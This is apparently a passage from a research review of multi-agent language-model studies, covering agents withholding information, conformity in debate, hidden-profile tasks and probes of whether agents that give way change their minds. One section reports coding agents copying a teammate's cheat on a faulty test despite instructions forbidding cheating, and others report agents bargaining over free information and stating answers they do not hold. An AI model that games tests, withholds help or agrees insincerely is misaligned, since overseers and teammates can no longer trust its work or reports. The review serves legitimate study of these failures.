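The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) draws the opposite conclusion. It argues that in games where nobody gains by defecting, any failure to cooperate must be due to a lack of coordination ability. The payoffs alone don't establish either conclusion, because an agent can withhold information without a good reason or fail to send information it was willing to share.

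### Could the agents be overloaded?

Having software make the requests removes one way to fail, so a group should do at least as well as before. Five of the eight models did better and o3 barely changed, but o3-mini fell from 50% of the ceiling to 17%, and GPT-5-mini from 39% to 19%. A general unwillingness to share can't explain these drops, because it would have lowered the earlier scores too, and by the main count o3-mini had been answering 95% of requests.

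The number of requests is a more likely cause. Answering is free in the environment, but the model still has to find each request in a long prompt and write out the name and value of each piece it sends. When software made the requests, the share of tasks that agents submitted once they held all four pieces fell from 95% to 61% for o3-mini and from 95% to 71% for GPT-5-mini. Submitting a ready task needs nobody's help and adds $10,000 to both the agent's revenue and the group's, so selfish and cooperative agents both have a reason to do it. GPT-5-mini answered a larger share of requests than before, 65% instead of 45%, but finished half as many tasks.

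Unsubmitted work explains only part of the shortfall. When software made the requests, o3-mini finished about 35 tasks. If those were 61% of its ready tasks, only about 58 were ever ready. The rest lacked at least one piece or received it too late. o3-mini answered 77% of requests in that condition. If a task needs four pieces from colleagues and each request independently has a 77% chance of an answer, all four arrive at the first attempt only about a third of the time. A moderate rate of unanswered requests can therefore cause a very large loss, whether the agents ignored those requests on purpose or overlooked them.

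It is not certain that o3-mini answered fewer requests than before, because Yadav and colleagues give its response rate as 71% for what appear to be the same baseline runs in a comparison of shorter and longer games.

The condition in which software does the sending has a related problem, because it prevents withholding but also relieves the agents of the work of answering. In that condition, o3 submitted every ready task, compared with 45% when it also had to deal with colleagues' requests. Its score of 95% shows that it can ask and submit when it has nothing else to do. A better test would limit how many requests an agent receives per turn. An agent that had only been overloaded should then answer all of them, while an unwilling one would still hold back.

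The comparison of game lengths offers some further support for overload. GPT-5-mini answered all requests in ten-round games but only 55% in 20-round games, and its output fell from 66% of the ceiling to less than 40%. An agent that was unwilling to share should have withheld information in the short games too. In a longer game, the prompt fills up with old messages, actions and thoughts, which makes it easier to miss a request. But bargaining may also take time to develop, so this evidence isn't conclusive.

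Yadav and colleagues also tested groups of 20, and models did worse than in groups of ten, but by much less than the reported figures suggest. As a share of the maximum number of tasks a group could finish, o3-mini fell from 50% to 47%, Gemini-2.5-Pro from 79% to 73%, and Claude Sonnet 4 from 65% to 51%. The paper reports that the share of ready tasks submitted fell from 95% to 47% for o3-mini and from 100% to 73% for Gemini-2.5-Pro. But each of its figures for 20 agents equals the number of finished tasks divided by 400, roughly the maximum for a group of that size, so they measure something different from the figures for ten agents.

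### Bargaining in the agents' written thoughts

The best evidence that some withholding was deliberate comes from the private thoughts that agents had to include in each reply to explain their strategy. Yadav and colleagues searched 8,807 of these for phrases about withholding information, using it as leverage or putting one's own tasks first. They found such phrases in 39% of o3's thoughts, 8% of GPT-5-mini's, and none of Gemini-2.5-Pro's or Claude Sonnet 4's. Although the instructions never mentioned a market, o3 also used market terms such as "trade" and "bargaining position" about 27 times per 1,000 words, compared with 0.9 for Gemini-2.5-Pro.

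An agent pursuing its own revenue could have a reason to withhold pieces, especially if the other agents were also trading. A single transfer doesn't change the sender's revenue, but over 20 rounds an agent might get the pieces it needs sooner by demanding something in return. Withholding would still go against the instruction to maximise the group's revenue, and it would usually be a poor plan because each round of bargaining delays somebody's task.

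Some of o3's thoughts look more like a misunderstanding of the rules. In one, it wrote, "Await replies before sending any information so I can retain what I need." But senders keep a copy of whatever they send. The standard prompt tells agents to "transfer" information and doesn't mention this, although an agent could notice that a piece it had sent was still on its own list. If o3 believed it was giving pieces away, helping did not seem free to it. In another thought, it called a piece with a value of 100 "a great bargaining chip", but a piece's value has no effect on what a task pays.

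o3-mini's thoughts provide little evidence of deliberate withholding. Only 0.1% of them contained the phrases, even though its groups averaged 27 tasks in the runs those thoughts came from, compared with 103 at baseline.

Yadav and colleagues describe the agents' written thoughts as reasoning that comes before the choice of actions, but the prompt's reply format puts the list of actions first and the thoughts last. A model that followed this format explained its actions after writing them down. Reasoning models such as o3 also reason before they reply, but the team did not analyse that reasoning.

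### Three remedies

Yadav and colleagues then tried three changes. First, they added an explicit protocol to the prompt, which told agents to request what they need, send what others request and submit tasks as soon as they can. Second, they offered a bonus of $1,000 for each piece sent, a tenth of what a task pays. Third, they hid the scoreboard that showed every agent's revenue, to discourage competition. The table gives the average number of tasks finished.

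| Model | Baseline | Protocol | Bonus | Hidden scoreboard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 161 | 165 | 163 | 162 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 132 | 140 | 126 | 112 |
| o3-mini | 103 | 129 | 123 | 133 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 94 | 166 | 137 | 118 |
| GPT-5-mini | 79 | 157 | 137 | 117 |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 62 | 75 | 68 | 64 |
| o3 | 34 | 63 | 100 | 42 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 12 | 19 | 14 | 25 |

If o3, o3-mini and GPT-5-mini were all unwilling to share, the bonus should have helped them more than the protocol did. It did so only for o3, whose output nearly tripled. GPT-5-mini gained more from the protocol, although the bonus and the protocol each raised the share of requests it answered from 45% to about 60%. Yadav and colleagues classify GPT-5-mini as limited by cooperation when discussing the automated conditions, but as limited by competence when discussing the protocol.

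DeepSeek-R1's large gains from the remedies may be overstated, because its baseline of 94 tasks in 20 rounds seems too low. It finished 76 tasks in games of 10 rounds and 215 in games of 30.

o3 had gained nothing directly by withholding, and the bonus's success doesn't reveal whether it was indifferent to its colleagues' revenue or trying to beat them. Suppose an agent values each dollar of a colleague's revenue at λ dollars of its own, and sending a piece raises that colleague's expected revenue by v. Sending is then worth λv to the agent. It will send if λ is positive, withhold if λ is negative because it wants to beat its colleagues, and have no preference if λ is zero. With a bonus b, sending is worth b + λv. If each of a task's four pieces accounts for a quarter of the $10,000, v is $2,500, and a bonus of $1,000 is enough whenever λ is above −0.4. The bonus should therefore persuade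 both an indifferent agent and a mildly competitive one.

Testing bonuses of different sizes would help distinguish indifferent agents from competitive ones, because a single dollar should be enough to get an indifferent agent to help but not a competitive one. Yadav and colleagues tried only one amount.

o3 did not behave as if it were simply maximising its income. Even with the bonus, it answered only 69% of requests, although some of the unanswered ones may have been duplicates that paid nothing. It also submitted 77% of its ready tasks, up from 45%, although the bonus did not pay for submissions. A bonus for sending also signals to an agent that it is supposed to send, which may have cut short some of the haggling. It would have been useful to compare the bonus with a plain statement that sharing is welcome, with no money attached.

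The effect of hiding the scoreboard is even less clear, because Yadav and colleagues removed public system messages and the record of the agent's own earlier thoughts along with it. o3-mini improved from 103 tasks to 133, which could mean that seeing colleagues' revenues had made it competitive. But a shorter prompt would also help an overloaded model, and an agent that can't reread its old plans may be less likely to continue a negotiation.

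### Later models

Nobody seems to have repeated the experiment with later models. The closest recent evidence comes from *Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence* (Wu, Pappu and colleagues, 2026), which tested 18 current models and scored each only on tasks it could solve alone. One part of the test measures whether a model acts unasked when its team needs something that is nobody's job, such as help for a struggling colleague. On that part, GPT-6 Astra scored 87 out of 100 and Gemini 4 Argon scored 73, while GPT-6 Luna scored 8 and Claude Haiku 5.5 scored 5.

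In this test, unlike in the experiment with free information, the strongest models were generally the most helpful. But Yadav and colleagues' agents received explicit requests, whereas these models had to notice the need themselves. A model that can solve a task alone may still fail to notice that a colleague is stuck, so a low score doesn't necessarily mean that it was unwilling to help.

Results from later models give some support to the finding that help depends on workload. *The Helpful Agent Problem* (Choudhury, Sarker and Zilberstein, 2026) found that agents with separate tasks and no shared reward often did each other favours, stopped when turns were scarce, and resumed when they were instructed to help.

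Prompt wording can also matter a great deal when payoffs stay the same. In *Unprompted coordination through shared memory in LLM agents*, Abrahamsson, Waseem and colleagues (2026) gave four agents a shared store without telling them that others could use it. Two of the agents each needed a number that only the other could compute. GPT-6 Astra agents read each other's entries in 50 of 50 runs when the prompt included a routine reminder to check the workspace again before submitting, and in 1 of 50 without it. A second, independently built version of the experiment gave the same result. Without the reminder, the agents didn't look at the store again after the others had written to it, though they hadn't been withholding anything.

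Instructions don't always make such a difference. When Anthropic had groups of agents build a computer game together, assigning roles or appointing one agent as chief executive changed little. Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Mythos Preview avoided conflicting edits mostly by keeping to their own files, while Claude Sonnet 5 worked on shared files and still got most of its changes accepted. Helping was not free in this setting, because an edit to another agent's file can conflict with that agent's own work.

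## How often do agents drop a correct answer to agree with their peers?

In multi-agent debate, each agent first answers separately. A program then sends each agent the others' answers and reasoning, and asks it to treat these as additional advice, examine its own solution alongside theirs and give an updated answer. A round ends when every agent has updated its answer without seeing the others' updates. After two or three rounds, the most common answer becomes the group's answer.

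*Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2023) introduced this procedure and reported better results on arithmetic and strategic reasoning. The hope was that agents would fix their own mistakes after reading a peer's correct working, and that agents with the right answer would spot the flaw in a bad argument. But an agent with the right answer can also switch to a peer's wrong one, and the 2023 paper already described its agents as "agreeable".

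Wynn, Satija and Hadfield (2025), in *Talk Isn't Always Cheap*, found that agents abandoning correct answers could make a group less accurate after debate than before it. They formed groups of three from GPT-4o-mini, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, in ten combinations, and compared each group's majority vote before debate with its vote after two rounds. Accuracy fell in all ten combinations on common-sense questions, in seven on general knowledge and in four on school mathematics. The worst case was a group of one Llama and two Mistral agents, whose accuracy on general knowledge dropped from 40% to 28%. More agents switched from right to wrong than from wrong to right, and an agent was most likely to give up a correct answer when nobody else in the group shared it.

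Many of these drops were small enough to be noise, and the score of a group of three GPT-4o-mini agents changed by less than one point on every benchmark. Ten of the 12 drops of three points or more were in groups without GPT-4o-mini, the strongest of the three models. The study shows that debate can do harm, mainly among weak models that may be poor at telling good arguments from bad ones.

Wynn and colleagues also told each agent that it would receive one point for a correct answer and none for a wrong one, and that its goal was to maximise its total. If agents had been sacrificing accuracy for agreement, this should have led them to keep correct answers more often. But changes from right to wrong answers did not become significantly rarer, and in many cases they became more common. This is weak evidence against the incentive explanation. An agent that takes its peers' agreement as a sign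 that they are right will follow them however much it gains from being right.

### Second thoughts or conformity?

An agent may change its answer even without peers, either because it takes a request to reconsider as a sign that something is wrong or because a model's output varies from one call to the next. Wynn and colleagues compared debate only with the vote before it, so some of the changes they counted may not have been deference.

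Hao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Flips Are Conformity*, separated the two. Five copies of GPT-4o answered 4,900 difficult multiple-choice questions, and the team followed up on 1,040 questions on which the copies disagreed, which gave 5,200 pairs of one agent and one question. For each pair, the agent reconsidered its original answer under three separate conditions: alone, after seeing its peers' answers, and after seeing both their answers and their reasoning.

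In 1,923 cases (37%), the agent changed its answer when reconsidering alone. In another 960, it kept its answer when alone but switched to a peer's answer when it saw what the others had chosen, which Hao and colleagues call strict conformity. In 487 more, it switched to a peer's answer only when it could also read the peers' reasoning. The table shows the direction of the changes.

| Change appeared with | Right to wrong | Wrong to right | Wrong to another wrong answer | Total |
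|---|---|---|---|---|
| No peers | 452 | 727 | 744 | 1,923 |
| Peers' answers (strict conformity) | 295 | 349 | 316 | 960 |
| Peers' answers and reasoning only | 166 | 146 | 175 | 487 |

In 1,466 cases, the agent started with the right answer and kept it when alone. In 295 of these cases (20%), it gave up that answer for a peer's wrong one. This is probably the best available estimate for GPT-4o, but it applies only to questions on which the group disagreed. The 295 cases make up about 1.2% of all 24,500 first answers.

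Conforming corrected slightly more answers than it spoiled. It might have corrected many more, but in about half of the cases where an agent was wrong and kept its answer when alone, none of its peers had the right answer either. Hao and colleagues therefore compared agents that were right with agents that were wrong but had at least one correct peer, adjusting for how many peers shared each agent's first answer. GPT-4o was only somewhat more likely to switch to a correct answer than to a wrong one. The wrong agents adopted the correct answer about 33% of the time, and the right agents adopted a wrong one about 24%.

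The count of 960 could be too high or too low. An agent that kept its answer in one run alone might have changed it in another, so some of the apparent conformity may be chance. But an agent that changed its answer alone is counted as having second thoughts, even if its peers would have swayed it anyway. On the same benchmark, DeepSeek-V4-Flash changed 12% of its answers when reconsidering alone and Qwen3-Plus changed 74%, so a raw count of changed answers in a debate is hard to interpret without this baseline.

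Strict conformity fits the definition of deference used here, since the agent saw its peers' answers but no reasons for them. It can be reasonable, because four other answers are some evidence about which one is right, though copies of one model tend to share their mistakes. To test how much accuracy depended on the peers, Hao and colleagues used the answer key to set how many of an agent's four peers were correct. With no correct peer, accuracy was 5.6%. It rose only to 14.0% with one correct peer, but reached 61.2% with two and 89.2% with three.

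Worthless reasoning can still sway an agent. In a further experiment, the team told an agent that its earlier answer was correct, then showed it a single peer with a wrong answer. They picked questions on which GPT-4o had seemed easy to mislead, so the rates are higher than in an ordinary debate. GPT-4o adopted the wrong answer 64% of the time when the peer only stated it, 78% when the peer added generic text that looked like reasoning but did nothing to solve the problem, and 87% when the peer gave a plausible but mistaken argument specific to the question. For DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the figures were 20%, 12% and 37%. Both models gave way most often to the specific argument, which is closer to being fooled than to being agreeable. Compared with the bare answer, the generic text made only GPT-4o more likely to switch.

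### Is debate better than reconsidering alone?

In Hao and colleagues' experiment, the majority vote was equally accurate whether agents reconsidered alone or after reading each other's answers and reasoning. It was right on 76.2% of the 4,900 questions at the start and on 77.35% after either kind of reconsideration. Compared with reconsidering alone, the exchange made 107 wrong group answers right and 107 right ones wrong, and it used 57% more tokens.

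In *The Cost of Consensus*, Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026) added a second control. Ten copies of a small model answered each problem and then revised their answers twice. In the debate condition, each agent read messages from its nine peers. In one control, the agents revised alone. In the other, they read messages about unrelated problems, which lengthened the prompt without giving any opinion on the question. The table shows how often the group's vote was right.

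| Benchmark and model | Debate | Irrelevant messages | Revising alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, Qwen2.5-7B | 58.8% | 63.2% | 61.0% |
| Mathematics, Ministral-3-8B | 20.7% | 31.3% | 48.3% |
| Mathematics, Llama-3.1-8B | 39.3% | 40.3% | 41.0% |
| Science and logic, Qwen2.5-7B | 60.7% | 65.0% | 66.7% |
| Science and logic, Ministral-3-8B | 62.0% | 65.3% | 65.3% |
| Science and logic, Llama-3.1-8B | 45.0% | 43.7% | 47.7% |

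Debate scored lower than revising alone in every row, although it used 2 to 3.5 times as many tokens. The differences for Llama could be due to chance. For the other two models, debate was significantly worse than the better of the two alternatives on both benchmarks.

In mathematics, Ministral agents with a correct answer abandoned it 70% of the time after reading their peers' messages. This seems to be a capability failure rather than deference, with the model losing track of its own working in a long prompt. The agents were not converging on each other's answers, since on average 42% of them gave the most common answer after debate, compared with 55% when they revised alone. Even irrelevant messages lowered accuracy from 48.3% to 31.3%, which accounts for more than half of the loss under debate.

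The evidence for deference is stronger for Qwen. On the science and logic benchmark, debate raised agreement from 82% to 90% while accuracy fell from 66.7% to 60.7%. Bertalanič and Fortuna report that Qwen agents adopted the majority's previous answer 85.5% of the time, but it is hard to interpret this as how often they deferred. The same agents abandoned correct answers only 12.9% of the time, and the paper doesn't give the corresponding figure for agents revising alone.

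Debate did slightly better in *Who Convinced Whom?* (Batra, Thukral and colleagues, 2026), which tested three small open-weight models and compared debate with agents reconsidering alone for the same number of rounds. Debate improved on the initial majority vote by about one percentage point in two models and by less in the third. However, unanimous wrong answers were 3.1 to 7.4 percentage points more common after debate than after reconsidering alone. An operator who treats unanimity as a sign that an answer is safe would therefore miss more errors.

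Batra and colleagues also varied how they described the source of a message. A stated track record affected the agents' answers more than a professional title did, which suggests that agents give some weight to how reliable a peer is. Many of the switches were settled before the agent wrote any reasoning.

### Facts that only one agent holds

In the debates described so far, every agent has the same information. In a hidden-profile task, each agent also has a fact that the others lack. The shared information points to a wrong answer, and the group can find the right one only by combining these separate facts. An agent that goes along with the group therefore withholds something the others need.

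In *Assessing Collective Reasoning in Multi-Agent LLMs via Hidden Profile Tasks* (Li, Naito and Shirado, 2025), four agents choose where to evacuate a village. All four know that West City has hotels ready, that East Town offers shelter, and that a mudslide has blocked the road to North Hill. Each agent also knows one further fact. The first knows that the river is almost level with the bridge to West City, the second that a dam upstream is about to release water, the third that a supply truck was heading for the tunnel to East Town, and the fourth that the truck has reported a fire blocking all traffic. Together, these facts rule out West City and East Town, leaving North Hill, which can be reached by walking trails.

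Across three such scenarios, GPT-4.1 agents chose correctly 1% of the time before talking and 20% after 15 rounds of discussion. A single agent with all the facts chose correctly 43% of the time. People did about as badly, choosing correctly 16% of the time after discussion and 42% when working alone with all the facts. They earned a dollar for a correct answer and another if everyone else in their group was right. They had nothing to gain by keeping a fact to themselves, so free-riding is an unlikely explanation for their failure.

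Deference can explain only part of the agents' failure. GPT-4.1 often failed even when it had all the facts, choosing correctly 43% of the time when guessing among the three options would give 33%. Li and colleagues also didn't tell the agents that they held different facts, so an agent had little reason to think that the others lacked its information. But in a task adapted from an earlier study with people, GPT-4o was right 98% of the time when it had all the facts and never right in a group, so the agents in that task clearly failed because they didn't pool their facts successfully.

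When Li and colleagues changed GPT-4.1's prompt from very cooperative to very combative, the share of agents choosing correctly rose from 18% to 34%. But 34% is about what agents would score by picking one of the three destinations at random, and under the most combative prompt, no group ever had a majority for the right answer. This suggests that the agents spread out over the options to avoid agreeing, although Li and colleagues take the rise as evidence that confrontation improves critical reasoning.

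In August 2026, Anthropic ran hidden-profile tasks with newer models and only two options, such as two candidates for a job. In groups of four Claude Mythos 5 agents, a majority chose the better option about 85% of the time, compared with only 17% to 36% for groups of the other models. Anthropic ran 400 episodes per model, so a gap this large is very unlikely to be due to chance. Single agents with all the facts nearly always chose correctly, so these models could weigh the evidence once they had it.

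In Anthropic's account, which matches findings about people, an agent either never mentions its private fact or doesn't press it once the others agree. Only the second is deference, because an agent that stays silent may not realise that its fact matters. The share of groups that chose well doesn't show which of the two happened. Mythos 5's success suggests that recognising a decisive fact and insisting on it depend partly on capability.

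### Copying a teammate's rule-breaking

Peers can influence what an agent is willing to do as well as what it answers. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave coding agents problems with a faulty test that no honest solution could pass. The instructions forbade cheating and told agents to report any task they could not complete. GPT-5.6 Luna rarely cheated alone, but it nearly always did after seeing a teammate's cheat marked as accepted in a shared record. When the record marked the cheat as rejected, fewer agents copied it, but most still did.

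The prospect of acceptance seems to be only part of why agents copied a teammate's cheat. It clearly had some effect, since many agents working alone cheated when simply told that work passing the visible tests would be accepted. But most agents still copied the cheat when the record showed that an audit had reversed the acceptance and penalised the teammate. They may not have believed that their own copies would be rejected, because they could run the tests themselves and see the copied code pass.

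Vaid suggests that agents may treat the accepted label as permission, or may copy the teammate's code simply because it works where every honest attempt has failed. The second explanation would also explain why rejected cheats spread. It fits Vaid's finding that 72 of 84 agents copied the cheat when it was presented as their own earlier attempt, compared with all 84 when it was presented as a teammate's work. Most of the copying therefore didn't depend on having a teammate to defer to.

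Claude Opus 5.5 never copied the cheat, and it reported the faulty test every time it saw an accepted cheat. Among GPT-5.6 Luna agents, a warning from an honest teammate in the team chat reduced cheating from 54 of 84 to 18 of 84 when the record had no labels. The warning helped much less when the record labelled the cheat as accepted.

### Can a debate keep the good changes and prevent the bad ones?

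Simply telling agents to think for themselves doesn't seem to work. Hao and colleagues identified the fifth of cases in which an agent was most likely to adopt a peer's answer and gave those agents a prompt that encouraged independence. Harmful switches fell by 1.4 percentage points and helpful ones by 2.1, with no detectable change in accuracy. The prompt worked well only when the team used the answer key, which wouldn't be available in practice, to select agents that were already right. Among the selected agents most likely to switch, it raised accuracy by 14.6 points.

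In one Anthropic experiment, an agent had to rely on four scouts, one of which sometimes lied, and weaker models trusted the liar too much. In the hidden-profile task, agents gave too little weight to a lone dissenter. Making agents more sceptical of all their peers would help with the first problem but worsen the second.

A more selective remedy is to control which peers' messages each agent reads. In *Group Perspective Matters*, Wu, Song and colleagues (2026) trained two small controllers. After each round, one compares the agents' conclusions and reasoning and chooses whose messages each agent reads next. The other adjusts how random each agent's next answer is. With Qwen3-8B, average accuracy in mathematics rose from 65.3% under standard debate to 72.3%, and average accuracy in question answering rose from 65.5% to 73.7%. Token use fell by about two thirds.

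In question answering, a majority vote without debate scored 68.2%, so part of the gain only recovered accuracy that debate had lost. In mathematics, voting and standard debate did equally well, so the whole gain was an improvement over voting too. Higher accuracy doesn't by itself show that fewer agents gave in to a wrong majority, especially since the second controller also changed how the agents generated their answers.

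Another approach corrects the vote without changing the debate. In *Minority Sentinel*, He, Qiao and colleagues (2026) had three models from different developers debate 1,754 questions. The final vote split two to one on 686 questions, and the lone dissenter was right in 175 of those cases, or about a quarter. The team trained a classifier to recognise when the dissenter was right, using signs such as whether the dissenter had held its position throughout and whether it had brought new arguments.

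When the classifier overturned a majority and this changed whether the answer was right, it replaced a wrong answer with a right one 81% of the time. A language model judging the same debates did more harm than good, possibly because it shared the debaters' blind spots. He and colleagues chose the classifier threshold that gave the largest gain on each benchmark, so the classifier may do less well on new kinds of questions.

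## Has an agent that gives way changed its mind?

Suppose a function returns 12, but an agent reads that three peers say it returns 15, and the agent answers 15 too. The peers' working may have convinced it. It may have taken their answer without working through the function. Or it may have worked out 12 and answered 15 anyway.

An agent that gives way may have been persuaded, skipped the work or agreed insincerely, and these point to different causes. An agent persuaded by a bad argument probably lacks the ability to spot the flaw. Holmström's theory predicts skipped work if effort is a burden to the agent. Insincere agreement suggests that the agent was trained to be agreeable or has a stake in getting along with the others. The remedies differ too, since telling agents to speak up only helps if they have an objection. Most studies of debate count changed answers, which doesn't distinguish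 the three.

### Asking the agent in private

The simplest test is to ask the agent again in a separate call and tell it that no peer will see the answer. In *What LLM Agents Say When No One Is Watching* (Ghaffarizadeh, Izadkhah and colleagues, 2026), two copies of a model played colleagues who disagreed about a decision, such as whether to submit a manuscript. On every turn, each agent stated its position off the record and then in public. One agent's two positions differed in about 3% of turns when it had no particular stake in agreeing, and in about 40% when the prompt gave it a career or funding reason to side with the other. With such a reason, the rate was 9% for Claude Opus 4.6 and over 90% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Extra background that only reinforced the two roles had almost no effect.

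This resembles a payoff test in that the behaviour changed with the stakes, but the stakes were those of a character the model was playing. A model that writes a convincing junior researcher will also write that character's caution, whether or not anything is at stake for the model. Ghaffarizadeh and colleagues don't treat the off-the-record answers as beliefs.

The same problem is more serious in *Everyone Conforms, No One Believes* (YS, 2026), where the prompt also supplied the private opinions. Sixteen of 20 agents received reasons to oppose a policy and an instruction to fit in. Depending on the model, 64% to 94% of these agents didn't publicly oppose the policy, and 52% to 92% still didn't when the prompt left out the pressure to conform. Models can evidently portray insincere agreement, but that doesn't explain why an agent drops an answer it worked out for itself.

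When agents start with knowledge of their own, the opposite can happen, and they may adopt an answer in private more often than they endorse it in public. Huang, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Believed but Not Said*, had ten agents discuss a factual question for 16 rounds while up to three of them kept asserting the same false answer. With three such agents, the others gave the false answer in private in 51.6% of turns and endorsed it publicly in 19.7%. When no agent pushed the false answer, 0.6% of agents ended up with it.

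A private answer might only summarise the discussion, so Huang and colleagues asked the agents again for their own views. The agents kept 86.4% of their false answers. Private and public answers differed partly because agents didn't have to commit to an answer in the open discussion, and they often hedged or changed the subject. But politeness can't explain why an agent would privately adopt a claim that it doesn't endorse in public. Agents also gave up facts they had known before the discussion. On one set of questions, Tencent's HY3 and OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B each knew 85% of the facts beforehand, but HY3 gave up 25% of those and GPT-OSS-120B gave up 80%.

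*Multi-agent discussion gains less when dissent is withheld* includes a mathematical model that combines public and private agreement. Let c be the chance that an agent that disagrees with the majority states the majority's answer anyway, and a the chance that it then adopts that answer in private too. Let γ measure how much more often open dissent leads an agent to correct its answer than to spoil it. In a group that is almost entirely wrong, the number of agents with the right answer changes each round by a factor of

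1 − ca + (1 − c)γ

The correct minority grows only if this factor is above 1, which requires c < γ/(γ + a). With a = 0.5 and γ = 0.6, for example, the group can recover if agents hold back their disagreement less than about 55% of the time.

The researchers then fixed the value of c in four models to control which answer agents stated. Making agents always state the majority's answer removed nearly all the benefit of discussion. Making them always state their own answer helped only GPT-4o-mini, whose public and private answers had differed. In the other three models, these answers already matched, so there was little hidden disagreement to reveal. When the researchers compared the same model with and without reasoning, agents without it privately adopted the majority's answer less often and benefited more from discussion.

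### Looking for the original fact inside the model

A private answer is still text that the model produces after reading what its peers wrote. Ni and Zou instead examined the model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing text, and first tried to read its multiple-choice answer directly from them. To check this method, they had a coordinator order agents to report a letter that was known to differ from their own answer. The method ranked the agent's own letter first in none of 1,000 cases, so it couldn't have detected insincere agreement either.

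They therefore looked for a fact behind the answer, using statements that take two steps to complete, such as "the capital of the country where the Sagrada Familia is located". To reach Madrid, the model has to go through Spain, which nobody mentions. Each agent first completes the statement alone, and only agents that answer correctly continue. Scripted peers then all give the same wrong answer, such as Rome, and the agent completes the statement again. If the model still represents Spain as it begins to write "Rome", the step behind its original answer has survived. Most of the evidence comes from questions about birthplaces and universities, because in three of the four models no agent gave in on a capital.

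Each layer of a model produces a vector of activations, h. The model normalises the final layer's vector and multiplies it by a matrix W to get a score for every token (a word or part of a word). The logit lens does the same to an earlier layer's vector, computing W·norm(h). The newer Jacobian lens estimates which tokens the activations at that layer would make the model more likely to produce. It computes W·norm(Jh), where J is the average derivative of the final layer's vector with respect to h.

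Ni and Zou measured how often the original fact was among the 100 highest-scoring tokens, out of at least 128,000, and subtracted the rate for an unrelated fact of the same kind. A score of 0 means the original fact appeared no more often than the unrelated one, and 1 is the maximum.

For each model, the researchers chose the layers, question types and hypotheses using one set of facts, and registered these choices before testing them on another set. This prevented them from searching the test results for a favourable layer. They changed the rule for choosing layers from one model to the next because no single rule worked for all four, but they made each change before that model's test.

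A second registered experiment replaced the agent's earlier answer with the words "(answer submitted)". The table shows how often agents gave in to three peers in each experiment, and the score for the original fact among those that gave in.

| Model | Gave in, earlier answer visible | Score | Gave in, earlier answer hidden | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 8% | 0.85 | 89% | 0.43 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 39% | 0.22 | 73% | 0.29 |
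| Gemma-4-E4B | 25% | 0.24 | 36% | 0.37 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 90% | 0.03 | 71% | 0.25 |

When agents that gave in could see their earlier answer, they still represented their original fact in three of the four models, though much more consistently in Qwen3.5-4B than in the other two. When that answer was hidden, they did so in all four. The model can therefore work out the fact from the question without relying on its earlier answer.

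That also makes the fact weaker evidence of dissent. A model may represent Spain simply because it has just read about the country where the Sagrada Familia is located, even if it now accepts Rome as the answer. Agents that gave in also represented the fact behind their peers' answer more often than an unrelated fact.

Qwen3.5-4B gave in to its peers 8% of the time when its own earlier answer was visible and 89% of the time when that answer was hidden. This increase is hard to attribute to a wish to please, because the peers said the same thing both times. The model seems to have resisted mainly because its earlier answer was visible. The agents were continuing a plain transcript in which three lines in a row ended the same way, so with its own answer hidden, the model may have just continued the pattern. Ni and Zou acknowledge that some apparent conformity arises even when the text has no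 speaker. But Llama gave in less often with its answer hidden, so pattern continuation can't explain the results for every model.

Llama instead seems to give way when it hasn't finished working out the answer. It yielded 90% of the time when peers stated only a wrong answer, but only 8% of the time when they stated the correct intermediate fact and drew a wrong conclusion from it. Once the text supplies that fact, such as Spain, only one easy step remains. Gemma yielded about equally often in both cases.

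Ni and Zou tested whether the surviving fact could still affect the answer by strengthening its representation in agents that had given in. In Qwen3.5-4B, this made the original answer the most likely one in 41% of cases, compared with 8% when they strengthened an unrelated fact. The figures for Qwen3.6-27B were 19% and 9%, and in Gemma and Llama the intervention had essentially no effect. Ni and Zou picked the best strength after seeing the results, so these figures are probably somewhat too high. Even so, Qwen3.5-4B is the best candidate for an agent that could still reach its original answer while stating another.

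A low score for the original fact doesn't show that an agent was persuaded. When the coordinator ordered agents to state a wrong answer, that score fell to 0.04 or less in every model except Qwen3.5-4B, although nobody had argued with them. An agent that has been told what to write may not work out the answer.

### Is the switch settled before the agent reasons about it?

To test when an agent settles on a new answer, Batra and colleagues took responses in which an agent changed its answer, cut them off before any reasoning, and forced the agent to answer at once. In Qwen3.5-9B, this immediate answer matched the eventual one in 65.4% of the changes made after reading peers' responses, but in only 22.3% of those made when reconsidering alone. The figures were 52.4% and 35.4% for Llama-3.1-8B, and 48.5% and 12.6% for Gemma-4-E4B. In about half or more of the changes made during debate, the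 agent's written reasoning supported an answer it was already set to give.

This makes the reasoning a poor record of why the agent switched, though the agent may still have been sincere, because reading a good argument can persuade it before it writes anything. One of the controls gave a puzzling result. When the team inserted the model's reasoning about a different question before forcing an answer, the gap between debate and reconsidering alone shrank from 43 points to under 5, mostly because the figure for agents reconsidering alone rose to 48%. One wouldn't expect that rise if the irrelevant text merely disrupted the peers' influence.

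Batra and colleagues also measured how far a peer's answer and the reasoning behind it each shifted Qwen from its own answer X towards the peer's answer Y, using the margin log p(Y) − log p(X). The answer alone raised the margin by 0.59, which multiplies the odds of Y over X by about 1.8. The reasoning alone raised it by 1.31, which multiplies the odds by about 3.7. An agent that was only matching its peers would need just their answer, so the larger effect of reasoning is some evidence of persuasion. But the team removed only the line with the final answer, and the remaining reasoning often gives the answer away. Hao and colleagues also found that even worthless reasoning can sway an agent.

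Relabelling a peer's response as the agent's own earlier one, without changing a word, multiplied the odds that the agent would give the answer in it by 2 to 4, depending on the model. These agents gave extra weight to responses labelled as their own, the opposite of what a tendency to defer to others would produce. This fits Qwen3.5-4B's resistance when it could see its earlier answer.

Batra and colleagues could tell fairly reliably from Qwen's activations whether the prompt had described a peer as a professor or as an ordinary member of the public, but the description hardly changed Qwen's answers. A model can therefore contain information that has little effect on its answers, and this may be true of the surviving facts in Ni and Zou's agents.

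Agents' agreement becomes less informative when they switch, whatever the reason. Three agents are equivalent to 3/(1 + 2ρ) independent voters, where ρ is the correlation between their chances of being right. On questions that had initially divided them, the three agents together were equivalent to only 1.02 to 1.07 independent voters after 12 rounds of debate, compared with 1.70 to 2.10 after reconsidering alone.

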